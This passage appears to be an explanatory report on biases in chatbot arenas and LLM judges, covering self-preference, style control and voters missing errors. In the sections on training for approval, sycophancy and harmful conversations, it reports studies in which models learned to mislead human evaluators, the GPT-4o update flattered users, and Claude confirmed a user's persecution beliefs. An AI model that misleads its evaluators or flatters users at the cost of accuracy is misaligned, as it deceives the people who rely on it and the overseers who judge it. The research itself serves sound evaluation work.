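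*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared how each judge ranked its own answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers. All the judges ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, and the two GPT judges did so most. But the result depended on the measure. On a five-point scale, Terra, one of the GPT judges, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. This can happen if Terra scores every model strictly.

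Han and Kim compared five judge models' ratings with human votes on the same answers. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite favoured models from their own companies more than voters did, while Haiku favoured its own company's models less. GPT-6 Luna did not favour OpenAI's models but strongly favoured Anthropic's. All five judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did. Excluding models from a judge's own company would therefore remove only some of the errors that favour particular models, which are the errors that can change the ranking.

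### Correcting a judge with a few human votes

If people vote on some of the comparisons, researchers can estimate a judge's bias and subtract it. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, combine a small set of comparisons that both people and the judge have decided with a large set that only the judge has decided. For each model,

corrected win rate = people's rate in the small set + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the small set),

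where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the judge. Suppose that in 500 shared comparisons people choose a model 51% of the time and the judge chooses it 57% of the time, while in 10,000 others the judge chooses it 58% of the time. With λ = 1, the corrected rate is 51 + (58 − 57) = 52%. The judge's bias towards the model is in both of its own rates, so it cancels.

The method also gives each model a range of possible ranks. With enough human votes, there is a chosen probability, such as 95%, that all the ranges contain the ranks people would give. This holds no matter how badly the judge matches people, as long as the comparisons with human votes have the same mix of prompts and models as the rest. Ranges based only on verdicts from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 or GPT-4 were often inconsistent with human preferences.

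Combining a mediocre judge's verdicts with human votes only slightly reduces the number of votes needed for the same precision. If two models are evenly matched, there are no ties, and the judge can give unlimited verdicts and matches a share a of human votes, the best weight for its verdicts is 2a − 1, and the fraction of human votes saved is (2a − 1)². At 70% agreement, the weight is 0.4 and the saving is only 16%. Giving this judge full weight would make the estimate less precise than using the human votes alone. A judge would need about 85% agreement to halve the number of human votes needed.

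Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, make stronger assumptions in order to correct single verdicts and identify what causes the bias. They assume that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, and that the judge also gives weight to features such as length or tone. In the simplest case, with two possible verdicts,

judge's log-odds = β × people's log-odds + the sum of each feature × its weight,

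apart from a constant. The method first finds how likely the judge is to give each verdict, either from the model's own probabilities or by running it many times. It then uses a small set of human votes to estimate β and the weights. Suppose the judge prefers a longer answer with 80% probability, which is a log-odds of 1.39. If β is 1 and the extra length accounts for 0.9 of that, the log-odds for people are 0.49, so about 62% of them would choose the longer answer.

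The corrected predictions matched people's judgments better than the raw verdicts did, in tests with six judges on Chatbot Arena votes and another benchmark. However, the correction can remove only the biases that researchers have thought to measure. If a judge favours one company's models for a reason missing from the list of features, the ranking may still be wrong.

Han and Kim cite a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, no correction for its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This condition often holds when the newest models are being tested.

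## Length, formatting and wording

People respond to an answer's appearance as well as its content. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same starting point, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the models' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the company's own arena, where an answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

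The models that write long answers may also be better models, so these figures don't show that people like length for its own sake. To separate the effect of length from that of model quality, researchers add features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula.

### The style control formula

Style control takes the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry odds w(A)/w(B), where w is a model's strength, and adds one term for each feature:

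ln(odds that A wins) = ln w(A) − ln w(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length. Each γ is the weight of that feature in people's votes, and it is the same for every model. The computer fits the strengths and weights at the same time. The published ratings use only the strengths, so they estimate how often one model would beat another if their answers had the same length and formatting.

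LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced the method on Chatbot Arena, measures each difference relative to the total:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B).

Answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore differ by a third, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 2%. These differences are then rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose A wins 62% of its votes against B when its answer is one standard deviation longer, and 50% when its answer is one standard deviation shorter. The log-odds of winning are 0.49 and 0. Equal length is halfway between these cases, so the log-odds there are 0.245 and A would win about 56%. If A's answer is the longer one nine times out of ten, its actual win rate is about 61%. Style control therefore cuts A's lead from 76 rating points to 43.

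If model A's answers were always longer than model B's by the same margin, votes between the two would not be enough to separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. Any estimate of the length effect would depend on votes about other models, and on the assumption that length matters as much in A's answers as in theirs. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises a related problem with length control in AlpacaEval, which needs both long and short answers from every model to give a reliable estimate but does not check for them.

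### From AlpacaEval to Arena's default ranking

A model's AlpacaEval score depended heavily on the length of its answers. The benchmark's judge compares every model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. When the developers tested GPT-4 Turbo against its own ordinary answers, it won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fitted the judge's verdicts with a formula of three terms:

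log-odds = difference in strength + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + difference in skill × difficulty of the prompt.

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry term. In the second, φ is the weight of length, which they estimated separately for each model. The tanh function levels off, so beyond about three standard deviations extra length makes almost no difference. The third term accounts for prompts on which the opponent is unusually strong or weak. To get the controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all the prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate then varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when it was instructed to be brief or detailed.

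The correction also let developers cheat in a new way, by cutting a model's worst answers to a few characters and leaving its best ones unchanged. The formula would then attribute the losses to the answers' short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. GPT-4 answers shortened this way scored 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the score to 12.2%.

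Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not yet control for style, so its ranking still reflected any preference its voters had for longer answers. The closer match is therefore evidence that GPT-4 valued length more than people did, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to value it.

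LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied the method to human votes in August 2024. Many people had been surprised to see GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, near the top of the ranking. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes its answers as full of lists and line breaks, and also notes that its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused too many requests. Style control addressed only the first of these explanations. It covered four features, with these weights:

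| Feature | All four together | Formatting only |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 0.249 | |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

An answer one standard deviation longer had 28% higher odds of winning, equivalent to 43 rating points. The three formatting features were worth only 3 to 5 points each. Without length in the formula, the weight of lists more than tripled, because long answers tend to contain more lists. When all four features were controlled for, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

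Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues. LMArena (2025) examined the style weights that July and found that they had been fairly stable over time. But in August 2025 Arena made the plain ranking the default for models that search the web, because style affected votes on them differently, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. It has also tested a version that adjusts for how positive an answer sounds.

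In May 2026 Arena added terms for two other biases in votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Answers on the left had an advantage, as did models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Hardly anyone would object to removing the left-side advantage, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better, whereas a longer answer may really be better.

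### The Compar:IA study

Compar:IA is the French government's arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed 137,113 of its French-language votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. They measured only the text on the screen when the user voted, because some conversations continued afterwards.

The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The researchers first considered each formatting feature alone, then all five together, and finally added length and several measures of language. Every estimate accounts for which models wrote the answers.

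| Feature | Alone | All formatting | With length and language | Last estimate in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% | 18 |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 11 |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 3 |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 6 |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4 |
| Length | | | 8.3% | 14 |
| Vocabulary variety | | | 16.8% | 27 |

An 11% increase in the odds of winning equals 400 × log₁₀(1.11), or about 18 rating points. It would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 52.6%. This small advantage exceeds the gaps between neighbouring models at the top of Arena's list.

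The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more headings, lists and bold text, so the formula has to divide one advantage among all four features. This division can depend on the sample. Huang, Wang and colleagues ran two rounds of voting, with 795 and 1,096 usable votes. The weight of bold text was 0.223 in the first round and −0.007 in the second, while the weight of length rose from 0.169 to 0.394. A developer who read only one round might conclude that bold text wins votes or that it makes no difference, depending on the round.

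Vocabulary variety is easier to separate from the other features because it is almost unrelated to length. The researchers measured it as the share of different words in each run of 50 words, averaged over the answer. The association was somewhat weaker, at 11.7% to 13.3%, when they used another measure or left out either common function words or capitalized words. Varied wording may be a sign of better writing, but it may also come from technical terms that a more specific answer needs. Readability scores made little difference once the other features were in the formula.

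Much of the apparent effect of bold text and varied vocabulary came from differences between models. When the researchers did not account for the models' strengths, the advantage for bold text rose from 11.0% to 29.1%, and the advantage for varied vocabulary rose from 16.8% to 32.3%. Models that people preferred for other reasons also tended to use more bold text and more varied words.

Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-OSS 120B, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The rankings changed this much even though adding the other features to formatting raised the share of votes that the formula could reproduce only from 63.5% to 64.2%. A model's habits affect nearly all its answers, so a small advantage in each vote adds up, and where many models have similar ratings, a few points can move a model many places.

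### Adjusted rankings and external benchmarks

On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. These changes look like corrections, because they bring the ranking closer to what most people who follow the field would expect. Other results were still surprising, with the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite staying in 4th place while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th.

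Zilinskas and colleagues therefore tested whether adjusted rankings agree better with benchmarks that use no votes. They compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven benchmarks, using Spearman's correlation:

| Benchmark | Models | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
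| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The drop across all seven is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same models appear in several rows. The comparison with Epoch AI's index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium either, so it did not cover the most striking changes.

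The formatting-adjusted ranking agreed slightly more with four of LMArena's preference rankings than the unadjusted one did, by 0.008 to 0.072, but those differences were not significant either. At most, the results show that style control did not make the French ranking a clearly better guide to capability.

Even a clear result would not have shown whether formatting is a bias. If voters like bold text for no good reason and stronger models happen to use more of it, the bias helps those models, and removing it could lower the correlation with benchmarks. Higher-rated models on Compar:IA did use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60 before adjustment and 0.46 after. Now suppose that headings help readers but weaker models use more of them. Removing the effect of headings could then raise the correlation, because benchmark answers aren't scored on headings, but the new ranking would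 ignore something users value.

### Bias or quality

Several findings suggest that voters reward appearance for its own sake. In medical comparisons, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers were longer even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety. On Compar:IA, an answer with more bold text had 15.8% higher odds of winning when the user voted after a single exchange, but 3.1% higher odds after a longer conversation. People may rely less on bold text once they know more about the two models, but users who continue a conversation may also have different tasks from those who vote at once.

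On Scale AI's arena, voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and the company suggests that they may associate a delay with careful thought. A delay does not itself improve an answer, but models that reason before they answer are slower, so adjusting for loading time can also remove credit for the reasoning. With that adjustment alone, the slower "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd to 7th, and the ordinary version fell from 2nd to 4th. Scale AI found that extended thinking helped on hard prompts but made little difference on most others, so the longer wait may have brought voters little benefit.

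There is also good evidence that formatting can be useful. *What Wins a Vote?* cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember material and apply it. The participants were learning from teaching materials, not choosing between chatbots, but someone who asks a model to explain a topic is in a similar position.

Voters also seem to consider whether formatting suits the task. Responses with code blocks had 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. Bold text had its largest advantage on requests for advice (38.9% higher odds) and no clear advantage on translations, where it usually has no purpose. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted the prompts with simple keyword rules, but voters who just liked the look of formatting would have no reason to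 reward it mainly where it is useful.

Length shows a similar pattern. An answer one standard deviation longer had 44.6% higher odds of winning when both answers were fairly short, but only 6.3% higher odds when both were long. This is consistent with people wanting complete answers, because extra text is more likely to fill a gap in a short answer than in a long one.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was among the features with the most weight in participants' ratings. At least for these participants, that weight partly reflected what they wanted and would have said if asked. In their comments, 32% praised detail and 12% praised brevity. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings.

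The votes alone are not enough to tell whether voters prefer longer answers for their length or for their content. Suppose a model adds a paragraph about side effects to its answer about a drug. The answer becomes longer and better, and it wins. The formula includes the answer's length but not the value of the new paragraph, so the weight of length rises. If the model regularly adds such paragraphs, style control lowers its rating for them. The votes and the weight could have been the same if voters had simply been impressed by the length. Including each model's strength in the formula does not help, because the same model can write a longer answer to one prompt when it has more to say.

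LMSYS acknowledged this problem when it introduced style control, using the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. A style-controlled rating is therefore best read as an estimate of how people would vote if answers looked alike. A company that reformats every answer before its customers see it may want that estimate, but someone who reads the answers as the model writes them has more reason to use the plain ranking.

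### Experiments that change style

An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing people the same content in different styles, but keeping the content the same is difficult. A model asked for a shorter answer may also give a less expert one, as the title of *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) suggests. The AlpacaEval test had this weakness, since an answer with "as much detail as possible" contains more information. The gap that remained after length control (41.9% versus 51.6%) could be leftover bias or a fair penalty for what the concise answers left out.

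*CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of which web pages AI search agents cite, kept content fixed more strictly. The researchers rewrote each of 113 pages twice, once in continuous prose and once with headings, short paragraphs, and lists or a table, so neither version had the advantage of being better edited. Both had to keep the same claims, quantities, names and caveats, and their word counts had to be within 25% of each other. A second model, which was not told the purpose of the texts, checked them for accuracy. The readers were AI agents, so the study can't show what people prefer, but an arena could prepare answers for human voters in the same way.

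In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had a model write answers with deliberate flaws, then had human raters and judge models rate them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is strong evidence that length and polish can outweigh accuracy, but weaker evidence about length alone, because a very short answer may leave out something the reader needs.

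The agents in *RSI Arena* provide a less controlled test. After the first round of votes, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to train it. The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. With style control, that model's deficit against Nvidia's own version shrank from 207 points to 35. If length were only a bias and style control had removed it completely, longer answers alone could not have narrowed the gap. A likely explanation is that the short answers were often incomplete. But the extra training may have improved the model in other ways, and style control's single weight for length may not correct accurately for such a large change.

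LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still urging arenas to do so, by randomly adding formatting to, or removing it from, otherwise identical answers. They also predicted that if bold text and headings win votes mainly by helping people navigate an unfamiliar answer, removing them would change more votes after a single exchange than after a long conversation.

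## Mistakes that voters miss and flattery that they reward

Every voter can see how an answer is formatted, but many can't tell whether it is true. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty and the voter doesn't know the right one, the voter won't penalize the mistake and may still prefer the answer for its confident tone.

An invented example shows how missed mistakes can affect a ranking. Suppose model A makes a mistake in 10% of its answers and model B in 30%. When a voter notices a mistake in only one of the two answers, she chooses the other. Otherwise she is equally likely to choose either, or chooses B 55% of the time if B sounds more confident. The last two columns give A's share of the votes, and the lower rows repeat the calculation for a more accurate pair of models.

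| Answers with mistakes, A and B | Mistakes voters notice | Same tone | B more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | All | 60% | 57% |
| 10% and 30% | One in five | 52% | 47% |
| 1% and 3% | All | 51% | 46% |
| 1% and 3% | One in five | 50% | 45% |

If voters overlook the same share of each model's mistakes, A's lead shrinks but does not reverse. B overtakes A only if it has another advantage, such as tone, that outweighs the mistakes voters notice. When both models are very accurate, a small advantage in tone is enough even if voters notice every mistake. B would gain more if its confidence made its mistakes harder to spot.

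### Assertive answers and overlooked errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much factual errors affect people's ratings and whether an assertive tone hides those errors. Now-obsolete models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of online workers checked 900 texts for ten types of fault, including factual errors, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5.

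Refusals lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors and misreported details from the prompt lowered them much less. Part of this difference may come from how reliably workers marked each fault. They agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a fault that people mark unreliably will seem to affect the ratings less than it does.

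Workers also let their general impression of a text affect their judgement of its accuracy. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a text written for a different prompt. Workers correctly rated it below the other text more than 97% of the time, but they also marked more factual errors in these texts, which came from the same models and should have been about as accurate as the rest.

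In a second experiment, with 1,500 texts, Hosking and colleagues gave some of the models hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the texts for errors themselves. Workers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. Workers also thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

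The researchers knew what they were testing, so their error counts are not fully independent. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), but people may simply describe good answers as assertive. In Wu and Aji's experiment, raters penalized short answers more than factual errors. This supports the finding that accuracy has little weight in ratings, but the experiment did not test the effect of tone.

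### Training a model on approval

If people approve of convincing mistakes, a model trained to win approval may learn to make its mistakes convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, a second small model wrote a program to solve a problem.

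The researchers trained the models with automatic scores meant to imitate human approval. For the reading task, they used two scoring models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, a program got full marks if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

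People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. The 10 programmers, students with Python experience, had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
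|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. On the reading task, the trained models invented statistics and quotations more convincingly and contradicted themselves less. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. Less effort by the judges doesn't explain the result, because readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

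Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the training half of this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it cut each text to fewer than 500 tokens, although the texts averaged about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, the shortened texts did not contain enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The scoring models never saw the text. Under these conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

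Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but with the full texts, a newer model and a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as it had in their copy of the original experiment. The newer model or the prompt therefore probably mattered too. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human judgements.

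The programming result may be sounder. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues reply there that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and that real raters don't have time to check long ones either.

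The critique leaves little evidence from the reading task that ordinary training on human preferences makes models misleading. But it doesn't undermine the experiment's finding about people. They could consult the text and were paid to be right, yet they accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. An arena voter who can't check an answer is in much the same position as the scoring models, because she can judge only the argument.

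### Citations on Search Arena

Citations can persuade people who never open them, though they should also make answers easier to check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on models that search the web. They opened the arena in March 2025 as a section of Chatbot Arena and in seven weeks collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

When the style-control formula included citations, their number had a weight of 0.209, so an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival had about 23% higher odds of winning. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had almost the same weight, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with votes.

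Voters therefore seem to respond to the presence of citations more than to what the cited pages contain. But an irrelevant citation does not make a claim false, and some of the citations classed as irrelevant came close to supporting the claim. An answer with many citations may also cover its subject more fully, which voters could reasonably prefer. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. A better test would show voters the same answer with good citations, with irrelevant ones and with none, but nobody has done this yet.

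The type of source had a smaller association with votes. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, with weights of 0.057 to 0.073, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, at −0.071. This may have reasons other than a preference for less reliable sources. In the rejected answers, some of the Wikipedia articles were too broad for the question, and others were out of date on recent events. In one example, the winning answer to a question about sports news cited a news outlet with more recent information.

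To check that people were not voting at random, the researchers had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, experts and users agreed 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With a sample this small, the margin of error is at least 9 points. The figure also doesn't measure how often users overlooked errors, since experts may disagree with a user simply because they don't know what she wanted. Miroyan and colleagues therefore treat the votes as personal preferences, not as judgments of which answer is correct.

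### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Voters who overlook a factual error would usually change their minds if someone pointed it out. Flattery is harder to correct because people may like it even when it doesn't help them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

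According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions three days after the release began and started restoring the previous version the next day.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The test group seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and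 it chose to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts.

A developer can't rule out such a fault just because quality scores and user preferences agree. They agreed in this case, but neither revealed the sycophancy, because none of the scores measured it and users either did not notice it or liked it.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later account, it added that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new training signal, and that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This is OpenAI's early assessment, and because the company changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

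### Experiments with flattering advice

Experiments can show whether flattery itself raises ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three with 2,405 people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. To measure how common flattery is, they first tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from an online forum where members had judged the person posting to be in the wrong. On average, the models took that person's side in 51% of cases.

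In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

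In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the ratings from the live conversations and one of the experiments with imagined disputes:

| Change with the flattering model | Imagined disputes | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
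| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |

People did not recognize the flattery. They described the flattering model as objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one. Making the tone friendlier or telling participants that a person had written the reply made no clear difference to how far they thought they were in the right, so the effect seems to have come from the support itself.

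These experiments probably overstate how much flattery would help a model in an arena. The live conversations compared the flattering model with one that treated the user's conduct as wrong whatever she had done, so some of the difference may reflect annoyance at unfair criticism. A balanced adviser might have done better. Participants also saw only one model each, so the experiments don't show how voters would react to a flattering answer beside a frank one. They might recognize the flattery, or they might find the frank answer even less pleasant by comparison.

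### Approval of conversations that may harm the user

Evidence from real users supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to look for conversations with the AI model Claude that could undermine a user's judgement. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The risks they looked for were that the user would form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the model, or let it make personal decisions for her. In some conversations, for example, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting her, or wrote every message in a romantic exchange.

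Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

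Approval depended on whether users had realized that something was wrong. The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with signs that the user had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted on the model's advice or accepted its moral judgements against their own values, and in many of these conversations the user expressed regret. One group of users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me".

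The data are observational, so they can't show that users would have rated a more careful answer lower. People who ask for this kind of support may be more generous raters in general, and each rating applied to the whole conversation, not specifically to the risky part. Sharma and colleagues did find the same pattern across subjects, so it isn't due only to people rating personal conversations more highly than technical ones.

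A score derived from preferences may reward this behaviour less than users do. Anthropic's preference model, which predicts which answer is better, was also trained to favour honest and harmless answers. The researchers had a Claude model write artificial prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to succeed. For each prompt, they had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked at random, so choosing by preference score did little to encourage or prevent the behaviour.

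### Whether arenas measure persuasiveness

Some commentators have suggested that arenas measure how persuasive models are rather than how good their answers are. They point out that voters decide for themselves which answer is better, that many prompts have no clear right answer, and that some models' ratings in 2025 were higher than earlier trends predicted. The higher ratings are weak evidence, because better reasoning or changes to the rating method could also explain them.

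The correlations between Arena ratings and capability indices are mostly around 0.7. This rules out the extreme view that voters reward a persuasiveness that has nothing to do with accuracy, because Arena ratings would then bear little relation to benchmark scores. It doesn't rule out milder versions of that view, since a more capable model may be both more accurate and better at sounding accurate.

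A better test is to change what a model knows while keeping its writing style much the same. Miroyan and colleagues came close to this by entering Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena both with and without web search. They hid the citations so that voters could not favour the search version for having them. Across 544 votes, neither version had a clear lead. On factual questions, however, voters preferred the version with search by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.012).

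In Search Arena itself, the version without search lost to models with search by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties, and its disadvantage was again clearest on factual questions. That result is less informative because its opponents could win votes with their citations. Even with citations hidden, the search version tended to give more exact dates, names and statistics, so voters may have rewarded precision without checking whether the details were right. Still, those details came from the web rather than from more persuasive writing, and the search version won on factual questions, where information mattered most.

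*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* reports that more capable models on Arena give more accurate answers on average, but that most of the variation in accuracy is between answers from the same model. The generally better model will therefore sometimes write the less accurate answer, and a voter who catches the mistake will rightly vote against it. The better model should still come out ahead over many votes if voters catch enough mistakes and its rivals are not much more appealing in other ways.

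Large differences in knowledge affect votes, so a persuasive but ignorant model is unlikely to lead an arena. But the evidence fits a narrower claim, that tone and agreeableness can decide the order among leading models that make few noticeable mistakes, as in the lower half of the invented example. Nobody has measured how much of the current order at the top these two traits explain.

### When people notice mistakes

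People notice some faults easily, such as a refusal or an answer to the wrong question. They also seem to pay more attention to substance when a question has a short, definite answer. In Search Arena, response length had a weight of 0.334 over all prompts but only 0.156 on factual questions, where extra text is less likely to be useful.

Being able to test an answer helps people catch mistakes, within limits. Before training, Wen and colleagues' programmers accepted 30% of wrong programs, while the readers accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers, though the people and tasks differed in other ways too. But the programmers' tests were much less thorough than the benchmark's, which averaged 34 per problem. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed an evaluator's first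 test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

Lack of time explains many of the readers' mistakes. They had three minutes to read a text of 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which takes about a quarter of an hour. Even before the models were trained to persuade, the readers misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The experts who caught factual errors that Chatbot Arena voters missed also took the time to look things up.

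A skilled reader who doesn't know the subject can still miss mistakes. A physician voting on a medical answer may recognize a wrong dose at once, while a careful editor would have to look it up. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced, but they had not read the texts before. Judge models have the same limitation, since those in Remeli and Hardt's study were poor at ranking models by factual knowledge when they lacked the relevant facts.

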